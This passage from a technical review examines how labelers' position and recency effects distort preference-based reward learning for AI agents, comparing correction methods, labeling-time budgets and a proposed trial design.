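| Run D, weighted | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Run C, weights dropped | 11 | 9.9 |
| Run D, weights dropped | 10 | 10.6 |

Run C has a good setup and a poor second segment, run D has a poor setup and a good second segment, and both runs end with two good segments. Models X and Y both predict that labelers choose D 60% of the time. Once the position weights are removed, model X trains the agent to prefer C and model Y trains it to prefer D. Collecting more labels of the same kind would never show which model is right.

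One solution is to add an assumption. For disconnected search data, *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) makes the average quality in the separate groups as equal as possible. Here that would mean assuming that setup segments are worth as much on average as later ones. If half of the segments of each type are good, this assumption puts the first weight at 0.49 instead of the true 0.40. The estimate is close only because the true averages, 2.5 and 2, happen to be close.

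Random presentation order is safer because different labelers see the same segment at different positions. Some see the setup last, for example. The weights then describe when a labeler sees a segment rather than where it falls in the run, and any importance the final segment has because of its content stays in its reward. However, labelers lose context when segments are shuffled. Where shuffling isn't practical, developers can look for runs in which setup work recurs, for instance because the agent has to reinstall a package halfway through.

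Position weights can be harmful when there are too few labels. Reward models usually start with rewards near zero, and in the weighted formula each training update changes a segment's reward in proportion to its weight. Suppose a preferred run contains four kinds of work that appear nowhere else in the data, and training raises its weighted sum by 2. With the weights from the example, a simple model that stores one reward for each kind of work raises the four rewards by 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67. When the weights are dropped after training, the last segment has four times the reward of the first. Training without weights would have raised each reward by 0.5, so the attempted correction has introduced a recency effect.

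### When the weight on the ending is justified

Suppose run E scores (3, 3, 3, 0) because the agent works well and then overwrites the only backup, and run F scores (2, 2, 2, 2) because the agent is clumsy but does no damage. With the same weights as before, F wins 8 to 7.2, and labelers choose it 69% of the time. Without the weights, E wins 9 to 8. If the developers agree with the labelers that a ruined ending should outweigh the good work before it, dropping the weights removes a judgment they wanted to keep.

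The fitted weights can't show which part of the emphasis labelers would defend on reflection. Knox and colleagues' delivery game already showed that people can have good reasons to care about the state a segment ends in. A separate term for the result keeps that part:

$$U=\sum_k w_k\,r_k+c\,O$$

As in the pilot regression, $O$ is the outcome of an independent check and $c$ is its weight. The agent trains on $\sum_k r_k+c\,O$, which leaves out the position weights but still includes the result. With $O=1$ for the intact backup, $O=0$ for the lost one and $c=2$, run F gets 10 and run E gets 9. Estimating $c$ separately from the last position weight requires runs that have the same result but differ in the quality of their last segment.

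An unfinished run has no result to check, but the end-state estimate in *SP3O* could substitute for one, provided the evaluator understands how the agent would continue.

Developers can also take the weights from the planted-defect test instead of fitting them to ordinary labels. Reviewers in that test have already removed the episodes in which a defect's position matters for good reasons, so any remaining effect of position should mostly be bias. The test needs one more copy of each episode, without the defect. If labelers mark as failures 20% of the clean copies, 30% of the copies with an early defect and 45% of those with a late one, the log-odds of failure rise by 0.54 for the early defect and by 1.19 for the late one. The late position therefore counts about 2.2 times as much, and developers can hold that ratio constant while they fit the rewards.

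Position weights can't correct every problem that outcomes cause. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that can gamble or play safe. The gamble leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one otherwise, and the safe choice is better on average. In three of the four comparisons in the small dataset, the preferred run is one in which the gamble led to the good state. The labels are correct, but the unweighted formula splits the credit between the lucky outcome and the decision to gamble, so gambling gets a higher reward than playing safe. Gao, Fang and colleagues instead fit a reward that depends on what happened next, then average it over the futures that usually follow the same decision in a large set of unlabeled runs. This lowers the gamble's reward, because most of the futures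 that follow it are bad.

### Weights that depend on what happens

Researchers have mostly tried *importance weights*, which depend on what happens in a step rather than where it falls in the episode, so a crash can count for more than an uneventful stretch wherever it occurs. They wanted to learn which steps led to a preference, a problem called *credit assignment*, not to correct order effects. Credit assignment gets harder as people compare longer stretches of behavior, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole trajectories despite this difficulty.

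*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. They argued that people are sensitive to remarkable moments and that earlier events affect how people rate later ones. Their network gives each step a reward based on everything up to that step and a weight based on the entire segment. The weights in a segment add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the rewards goes into the Bradley-Terry formula.

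The researchers labeled 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task themselves. The table shows average scores for agents trained on the resulting rewards. Both baseline models add up rewards with equal weights, and one also uses information from earlier steps.

| Simulated tasks | Equal weights, no memory | Equal weights, with memory | Learned weights | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
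| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain was large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. The models compared also used different types of network, so the weights may not explain all of the gain. In one maze, the weights spiked when the robot turned toward the goal or flipped over, which suggests that the network had learned to weight events that mattered to the labelers.

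Kim and colleagues drop the weights before they train the agent, as in the A and B example. But their network receives each step's position when it calculates the rewards, so the rewards themselves could favor late steps. Part of that problem may disappear during the agent's training, because the network then scores each step as the last one in a window of recent steps. Most steps would then get the same advantage, though nobody checked whether that happens.

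In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) build the weights into the reward. They train a second network to predict the next state of the environment and measure how much attention it gives each earlier step. They then train the reward model to move its rewards toward the same proportions. If the reward model gives a run a total of 10 and the attention shares are 10%, 20% and 70%, the targets for the three steps are 1, 2 and 7. If the second network emphasized late steps, the agent would therefore be trained on rewards that emphasize them too.

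Verma and Metcalf used only synthetic labels, from a program that picked whichever segment had the higher true reward, so there was no human order effect to remove. Their method averaged a normalized success rate of 0.66 on robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.56 for the method it extends. It still performed well when the program mislabeled 20% of the pairs, but those errors didn't consistently favor endings the way a recency effect would. They acknowledge that the steps their network attends to may not be the ones people care about.

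A method that searches an expert's example for similar steps is the work of Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For each step in a labeled segment, it finds the most similar step in the example and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. Closer steps get higher weights:

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d_j/\tau)}$$

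With $\tau=0.7$, which worked best in the tests, steps at distances of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A very large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal. A step's position does not directly affect its weight, but an expert example that mostly resembles the ends of runs would give more weight to steps near the end.

They trained agents on 200 comparisons by experienced annotators for each of two robot-arm tasks. The agents succeeded 56.4% of the time at closing a box and 70.0% at sweeping an object into a hole, while Kim and colleagues' method reached 19.2% and 39.2% on the same labels. That test didn't include the same model with equal weights. In a separate test without the human labels, equal weights gave 2.0% and 24.8%, and the search-based weights gave 41.2% and 64.4%. However, the weighted method also learned from the expert example, which the equal-weight model lacked.

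The agent trains on the learned rewards without the weights, but the weights still influence those rewards. Gao and colleagues attribute the method's success to the larger training updates that important steps receive. The same mechanism could put a recency effect into the rewards when position weights are used with too few labels. It helps if the emphasized steps are important and does harm if they are only the most recent.

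They also tried building their weights into the reward, following Verma and Metcalf. With 200 labels, that version had a 36.8% success rate on a sweeping task, compared with 74.8% for the weighted sum. Two other tasks showed smaller differences in the same direction. They suspect that the extra target for each step's reward conflicts with the preference labels.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses exponential recency, though not in a preference model. It draws on 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could step in at any time. One version of the method assumes that a person's opinion of the robot's behavior falls steadily until they intervene. Another, inspired by the peak-end rule, assumes that it rises to a peak and then falls. The steady-decline version was better at inferring the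 person's goal and predicting when they would correct the robot.

For the forecasts, a network received the estimated values of the last 100 moments, a tenth of a second apart, with each value multiplied by a decay factor once for every step back in time. At a factor of 0.7, a value from one second earlier keeps less than 3% of its size. Five of the six models had the lowest error without decay. For the steady-decline model, the average error was 1.49 seconds at a factor of 0.7 and 1.18 seconds without decay. The network could learn its own weighting of the history, so decay mostly removed information, and the result doesn't show that people weigh moments evenly.

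| Work | What gets more weight | Result with human data | Weights in the agent's reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Steps that a network learns to emphasize | Higher scores than equal weights, especially in mazes | Dropped, but the reward can depend on position |
| Verma and Metcalf | Steps that help predict the next state | None, since all labels were synthetic | Yes, as targets for the reward |
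| Gao and colleagues, search-based | Steps that resemble an expert's | Higher success than learned weights on two tasks | Dropped, but they shape the learned reward |
| Wang and Fitzgerald | Recent moments, in forecasts only | No decay was best for five of six models | No agent trained |

All of these tests used simulated or real robots, not long logs of software agents. None compared the reward an event gets early in a run with the reward the same event gets late in a run, so they can't show whether any of the methods reduces an order effect.

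### Why better predictions don't mean less bias

A preference model predicts labels better when it describes the labelers more accurately, including their biases. In the A and B example, labelers choose B 88% of the time. On that pair, the formula with the labelers' weights has an average loss of 0.37, a coin flip has 0.69, and the correct rewards with equal weights have 1.89. A team that chose its reward model by how well it predicts labels would therefore reject the unbiased one.

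Two models can also predict the labels equally well when only one of them has separated position bias from reward. A model with correct rewards and position weights gives B an 88% chance of being preferred, and so does an unweighted model that overrates edits. Once the position weights are removed, the first model ranks A higher, but the second still ranks B higher.

In *PrefMMT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe an unweighted model, which adds up the rewards in a segment. Any emphasis the network learns is therefore part of each step's reward and is used directly to train the agent. On four of their twelve tasks, a rival model produced a better agent. They compared the models' predictions on those tasks with people's choices on 50 new pairs, and their model matched people more closely each time. They see this as a sign of better alignment with human preferences. It also shows that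 the model closest to people's choices doesn't always produce the best agent, although the differences in the agents' scores were small.

Agents' task scores are better evidence than predictions because they don't depend on the labelers. But most of these tasks measure whether a robot reaches a goal or how well it moves, so an agent trained on a reward that undervalues good early work could still score well. Kim and colleagues also had people compare the finished agents, but the judges came from the same group of researchers who had provided the labels, and such judges would bring the same order effects to both tasks.

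Developers can test the correction directly by running the planted-defect experiment on the reward model. They insert the same harmless-looking but serious defect, such as opening a private file, at different points in runs the model hasn't seen, and add up the rewards without the weights. If the defect lowers the total by 3 points wherever it occurs, the correction has worked for that defect. If it lowers the total by 1 point early and 4 points late, the rewards still contain a recency effect. The only labeling time required is for reviewers to check that the defect does equal harm in each position.

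Even a successful fit may remove only part of the order effect, because it assumes that each position has a fixed weight. In the belief-adjustment model, a segment's weight depends on what came before it. With full sensitivity and a starting belief of 0.5, a good segment (+0.6) in second place raises the belief by 0.12 if the first segment was equally good, and by 0.48 if the first was equally bad. The second position would therefore need four times as much weight after the bad segment as after the good one. If labelers behave this way, the fitted weight will fall somewhere in between, and the remaining order effect will distort the estimated rewards.

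## Choosing a protocol within a labeling budget

Nearly every remedy described so far takes labeler time that could go into labeling more episodes. Whether a remedy is worth that time depends first on how long an ordinary label takes, and published times vary more than tenfold.

### How long a label takes

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotation took an average of about 20 minutes per run for customer-support agents and 30 minutes for coding agents. The three annotators each had more than ten years' experience in data science. They were reviewing steps that language models had already flagged because they looked wrong, about five per run, rather than giving overall labels. They decided whether each flag was right, right about the location but badly explained, or unjustified. About a quarter of the 1,131 flags were unjustified.

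The annotators could see the whole run, but they reviewed only runs with at least one flag and weren't asked to look for errors the models had missed. Pisupati and colleagues chose this design to save time, and they describe evaluating a run without flags as more cumbersome. Giving a run an overall label from scratch could therefore take longer than their figures suggest.

For TRAIL, where people did search for the errors themselves, Deshpande and colleagues report 30 minutes for a research run and 40 for a coding run. Four rounds of verification at 20 minutes each brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. Pisupati and colleagues cite two hours as the time it takes to annotate a coding run, but two thirds of that is verification. *Memento No More* (2025) allows only 5 minutes to read a failed run and identify the mistake, assuming that the reader already knows the kind of task.

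The budget below uses 25 minutes, halfway between the two *Counsel* averages. That is probably too low for long coding runs.

### A budget for 200 episodes

Giving each of 200 episodes a single overall label takes 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours, at 25 minutes per episode. The table adds the time for each remedy, with each episode cut into five segments. These added times are assumptions, because nobody has compared how long these protocols take on agent runs.

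| Protocol | Assumed extra time per episode | Minutes per episode | Hours for 200 episodes | Hours if every episode gets two labels anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single overall label | None | 25 | 83 | 167 |
| Position weights, with 60 episodes shown in random segment order | 10 minutes on each of the 60 | 28 | 93 | 187 |
| Segment scores, one labeler, original order | 1 minute per segment | 30 | 100 | 200 |
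| Checklist | 8 minutes to find and cite evidence | 33 | 110 | 220 |
| Scattered segments with context summaries | 3 minutes per segment to get oriented, 5 to check the summaries | 45 | 150 | 283 |
| Forward and reversed viewing, two labelers | A second reading, plus 5 minutes because reverse order is confusing | 55 | 183 | 183 |

The figure for the checklist protocol adds about a third to the reading time, roughly the difference Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found between their checklist and their text summary. The scattered protocol assumes that a language model drafts the summaries. This has some precedent in LongRCA Bench, where Zhang and colleagues gave annotators model-written summaries of what happened in each part of a run, without judgment about the root cause.

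The most important assumption, shown in the last column, is how many labels per episode the team would otherwise collect. If the team planned to collect one, forward and reversed viewing adds more labeling time than any other protocol in the table. If it already planned to collect two, this protocol adds the least, because reversing one of the two readings takes only 5 extra minutes.

A second label usually adds less than the first. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) tested how much other people's labels help predict one annotator's label for the same item. Across three datasets of emotions in conversation, the second of these labels improved the prediction only 32 to 38% as much as the first. If the same is true of labels for agent episodes, a team should be reluctant to double its labels just for reversal.

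The ranking also depends on reading time, because reversal requires a second reading, while most of the extra time for scattering is a fixed amount per segment. With the other assumptions unchanged, reversal takes less time than scattering for runs that take less than 15 minutes to read, and more for longer ones. For a log that takes two hours to read, reversal would take 245 minutes and scattering 140.

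The time estimate for the checklist could change the most. The table assumes that labelers read the whole run before answering the questions. If they only searched the log for the answers and finished each run in 15 minutes, the checklist would take 50 hours, less than ordinary labeling takes, but they would miss anything the list left out.

Sixty episodes are unlikely to be enough to estimate position weights, even though the table shows that they add little to the labeling budget. Suppose the quality of each segment varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the overall ratings contain 1.5 points of random error. Even if the developers knew every segment's quality exactly, the estimated difference between the first and last weights would have a standard error of 0.14. If the true weights were 0.1 and 0.3, the estimated difference would often be indistinguishable from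 zero. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 220 episodes in random order, more than this project has. A reward model that must also learn the segments' quality needs even more episodes.

### A decision procedure

The planted-defect pilot described earlier needs 480 labels to detect a rise in failure verdicts from 30% to 45%. At 25 minutes each, that takes 200 hours, more than twice as long as labeling the 200 episodes. A smaller version with 40 labels per position takes 50 hours but can reliably detect only a very large rise, such as from 30% to 60%. A full pilot therefore makes sense for a team that will label thousands of episodes with the same instructions, or for several teams that share the result.

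A team that doesn't have the budget for one could reasonably start by scoring segments in their original order and checking the result separately. In the example, this takes 17 hours more than ordinary labeling. It keeps the context intact and produces segment scores that the team can inspect later.

With a pilot result, the choice can proceed as follows.

1. **Look at what kind of order effect the pilot found.** If a large pilot found none, keep the single overall label and spend the money on more episodes. If labelers overlooked the defect more often in some positions, use a checklist or software that finds such events. If they noticed it equally often but punished it unequally, use segment scores and a fixed formula. Reversal is an option only if the weights rise or fall steadily.

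2. **Decide whether the labels will compare agents or train on single runs.** To compare two agents, the team can show half of each agent's runs forward and half in reverse, with one reader per run. This takes about 92 hours for 200 episodes. Individual labels will still be distorted, but a steady tilt toward one end will largely cancel in each agent's average. A reward model learns from the individual labels, so it needs a protocol that corrects each one, such as segment scores or two readings of the same run.

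3. **Test how much later steps depend on earlier ones.** Take one segment from each of 20 runs and have someone score it with only a factual note for context. Then have the same person read the whole run and score the segment again. This takes about ten hours. If many scores move by 2 points or more out of 10, keep the original order and have one person read the whole run. If few scores move, scattering is safe enough to consider.

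4. **Ask whether a single error can decide the verdict.** If deleting customer data makes a run unacceptable whatever else happened, add a veto, and have software or a second reader look for that event specifically.

For the third step, it also helps to know what happened to each error. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators sorted 331 errors that hadn't decided the outcome of a run into those the agent repaired, those that persisted, and those that stayed unrepaired but dormant. Someone scoring an isolated segment can't tell these apart. If most early errors in a sample were later repaired, isolated scores will be too low for the beginnings of runs.

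In the fourth step, annotators should judge whether a fatal error occurred, not where in the episode it happened. The annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* reached only moderate agreement on which steps were wrong (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.538, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the LongRCA Bench annotators often chose root causes many steps apart. A veto based on a plain fact, such as whether the customer table still exists, would avoid the disagreement that comes with locating the exact step.

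Suppose the 200 episodes are coding runs for training a reward model. In the pilot, labelers noticed early and late defects equally often but penalized late ones more, and half of the isolated scores changed after the full reading. The procedure then leads to one labeler scoring the segments in their original order, an independent check of the final code, and a short list of vetoes. This is the 100-hour row of the table, excluding any software checks.

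### Remedies that help each other and remedies that conflict

Segment scores and a checklist complement each other because the scores measure the quality of ordinary work and the checklist records specific events that an average would dilute. Developers who use both must avoid counting the same mistake twice, for instance by asking labelers to leave any event with its own penalty out of the segment score.

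Random segment order is also worth combining with position weights, because the reordered episodes help separate the weights from the rewards. The fitted weights can then correct the rest of the dataset, but only if labelers weight positions the same way in shuffled episodes as in episodes shown in their original order. Labelers who find a shuffled log confusing may weight its positions differently.

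Correcting for an order effect in both the labels and the preference model creates a new bias. Suppose a pilot shows that labelers count late segments 2.2 times as much as early ones, and the developers build that ratio into the preference model. If they later switch to a label formula that weights segments evenly but keep the ratio, the model will fit the new labels by giving late work less than half the reward it should get. They need to re-estimate the position weights after every change of protocol, or drop them.

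Reversed viewing conflicts with several other measures:

- A cumulative rating ("How good is the run so far?") makes little sense when the labeler starts at the end.
- Hiding the result until the labeler has answered the other checklist questions is pointless if the final segment comes first.
- A diary of events becomes harder to keep, because the labeler records repairs before the mistakes they fix.

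In *CodeTracer* (2026), each annotator took a set of coding tasks along with all the runs on them, from 15 combinations of model and agent software. This let annotators get to know each task well and compare how different agents approached it. They would lose that advantage if they were given segments from random tasks instead.

One compromise is to scatter segments among labelers within a task. If five labelers share the 15 runs on one task and each run has five segments, each labeler can score one segment from every run, with three from each position. Each labeler then learns the task only once and never sees two segments of the same run. If that cuts the time needed to get oriented from 3 minutes per segment to 1, the scattered protocol takes 117 hours instead of 150. It still suits only tasks whose parts make sense by themselves.

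### A trial on agent episodes

A trial could compare all six protocols from the budget table on the same agent runs. Each run would have four versions, one clean and three with the same defect planted early, midway or late. Reviewers would screen the runs first, as in the pilot.

Each labeler should use only one protocol, assigned at random. Someone who has worked with a checklist will probably keep looking for its items afterwards, so having everyone try every protocol would make the differences between protocols harder to measure. No labeler should see two versions of the same run.

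The groups should get equal labeler time rather than equal numbers of episodes, because a slow protocol has to be better than what the same people could achieve by giving more ordinary labels. Suppose each group gets 500 hours, for a total of 3,000. Under the assumed times above, the ordinary group could label 1,200 episodes, or 300 of each version, while the forward-and-reversed group could label about 545, or 136 of each version, reading each episode twice.

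Labelers should give scores from 0 to 10, which require far fewer labels than pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose ordinary labelers deduct 1 point more for a late defect than for an early one, and the scores have a random error of 1.5 points after accounting for differences between labelers and episodes. If forward and reversed viewing halves that 1-point gap, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. This estimate does not include any correction for testing five remedies against the same control group.

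The number of labelers matters as well as the number of hours. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that statistical tests need larger budgets once they account for each rater's habits across items. For a dataset on toxic language, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20. Twenty people working 25 hours each would therefore be better than five working 100 hours each, because in a group of five, one labeler's unusual strictness could be mistaken for an effect of the protocol.

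#### Position effect and accuracy

The main outcome is the difference between scores for early and late defects, along with any extra leniency toward defects in the middle. The trial also has to measure whether labelers score defective runs below clean ones. If tired labelers gave every run a 6, there would be no position effect, but the labels would be useless.

Planted defects are a limited test of accuracy because they must not disrupt later steps, as real errors often do. *AgentHorizon* (2026) describes a way to get known failures without editing a log. Professional annotators designed pairs of slightly different computer tasks and recorded themselves completing both, so a correct recording of one task is a failed attempt at the other. For example, one task might be to archive last year's invoices, and the other to archive only those that customers have paid. If the annotator archives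 all of them, the recording is a success for the first task and a failure for the second.

Every step in such a recording is natural, and because the developers chose the mismatch, they know that the run fails. They could also choose pairs that diverge early or late, although this wouldn't isolate position as cleanly as moving one defect. The method is labor-intensive, at a reported 4 hours of annotation for each of 850 recordings, and the recordings show people at work instead of agents. A sensible plan would use planted defects to measure the position effect and a smaller set of task pairs to measure accuracy.

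Puzzles that a program can check step by step are another source of known errors. *MAADBench* (2026) uses them to test software that detects errors in multi-agent systems. The detectors tended to miss the first error in a chain more often than the same kind of error on its own, though detection rates differed by at most about 4 percentage points. If people behave similarly, isolated planted defects will make labelers look slightly more accurate than they are.

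The trial should also record time and confidence, because a protocol can make people more confident in their mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a checklist that had this effect.

#### The learned reward

The last outcome is whether better labels lead to a better reward model. The researchers would train a separate model on each group's labels and run the planted-defect test on each model, as developers can do after fitting position weights.

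They would also need to know whether the reward model ranks whole runs correctly. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, used in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, compares how two reward functions rank the same runs. In that paper, the reference was the known reward of a simulated robot task. Software agents rarely have a known reward, so the trial would need tasks that a program can score thoroughly, with points for the quality of the work as well as the result. Using people's overall labels as the reference would favor whichever protocol best preserved the order effects in those labels.

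A large training set can hide a difference between protocols. Knox and colleagues split their 1,812 human preferences into sets of different sizes and learned a reward from each. With roughly 18 to 91 preferences per set (20 to 100 sets), the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With about 181 or more per set (ten sets or fewer), both always did. A trial should train on both small and large subsets, because a protocol that helps with 100 labels may make no visible difference with 1,000. More data won't necessarily remove an order effect, though, since the same bias can be present in every label.

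### How rarely people test these methods

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) reviews 45 studies of preference-based algorithms from 2012 to 2024. In 22 of them, researchers validated the algorithm with human participants other than themselves. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* describes this as fewer than half, but the review lists one reference both with and without such participants, so the true share could be exactly half.

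Most of the human tests were small, with a median of 19 people in the 18 studies for which Muslimani and Taylor give a number. Only 41% of the studies with outside participants included non-experts. The review excludes preprints and work on language models, so it provides little evidence of how often developers test labeling methods for today's software agents.

When researchers simulate a human judge, they usually use a program that compares the true rewards of two clips. They could add an order effect to the program, but the test's usefulness would then depend on whether the invented effect resembles the real one.
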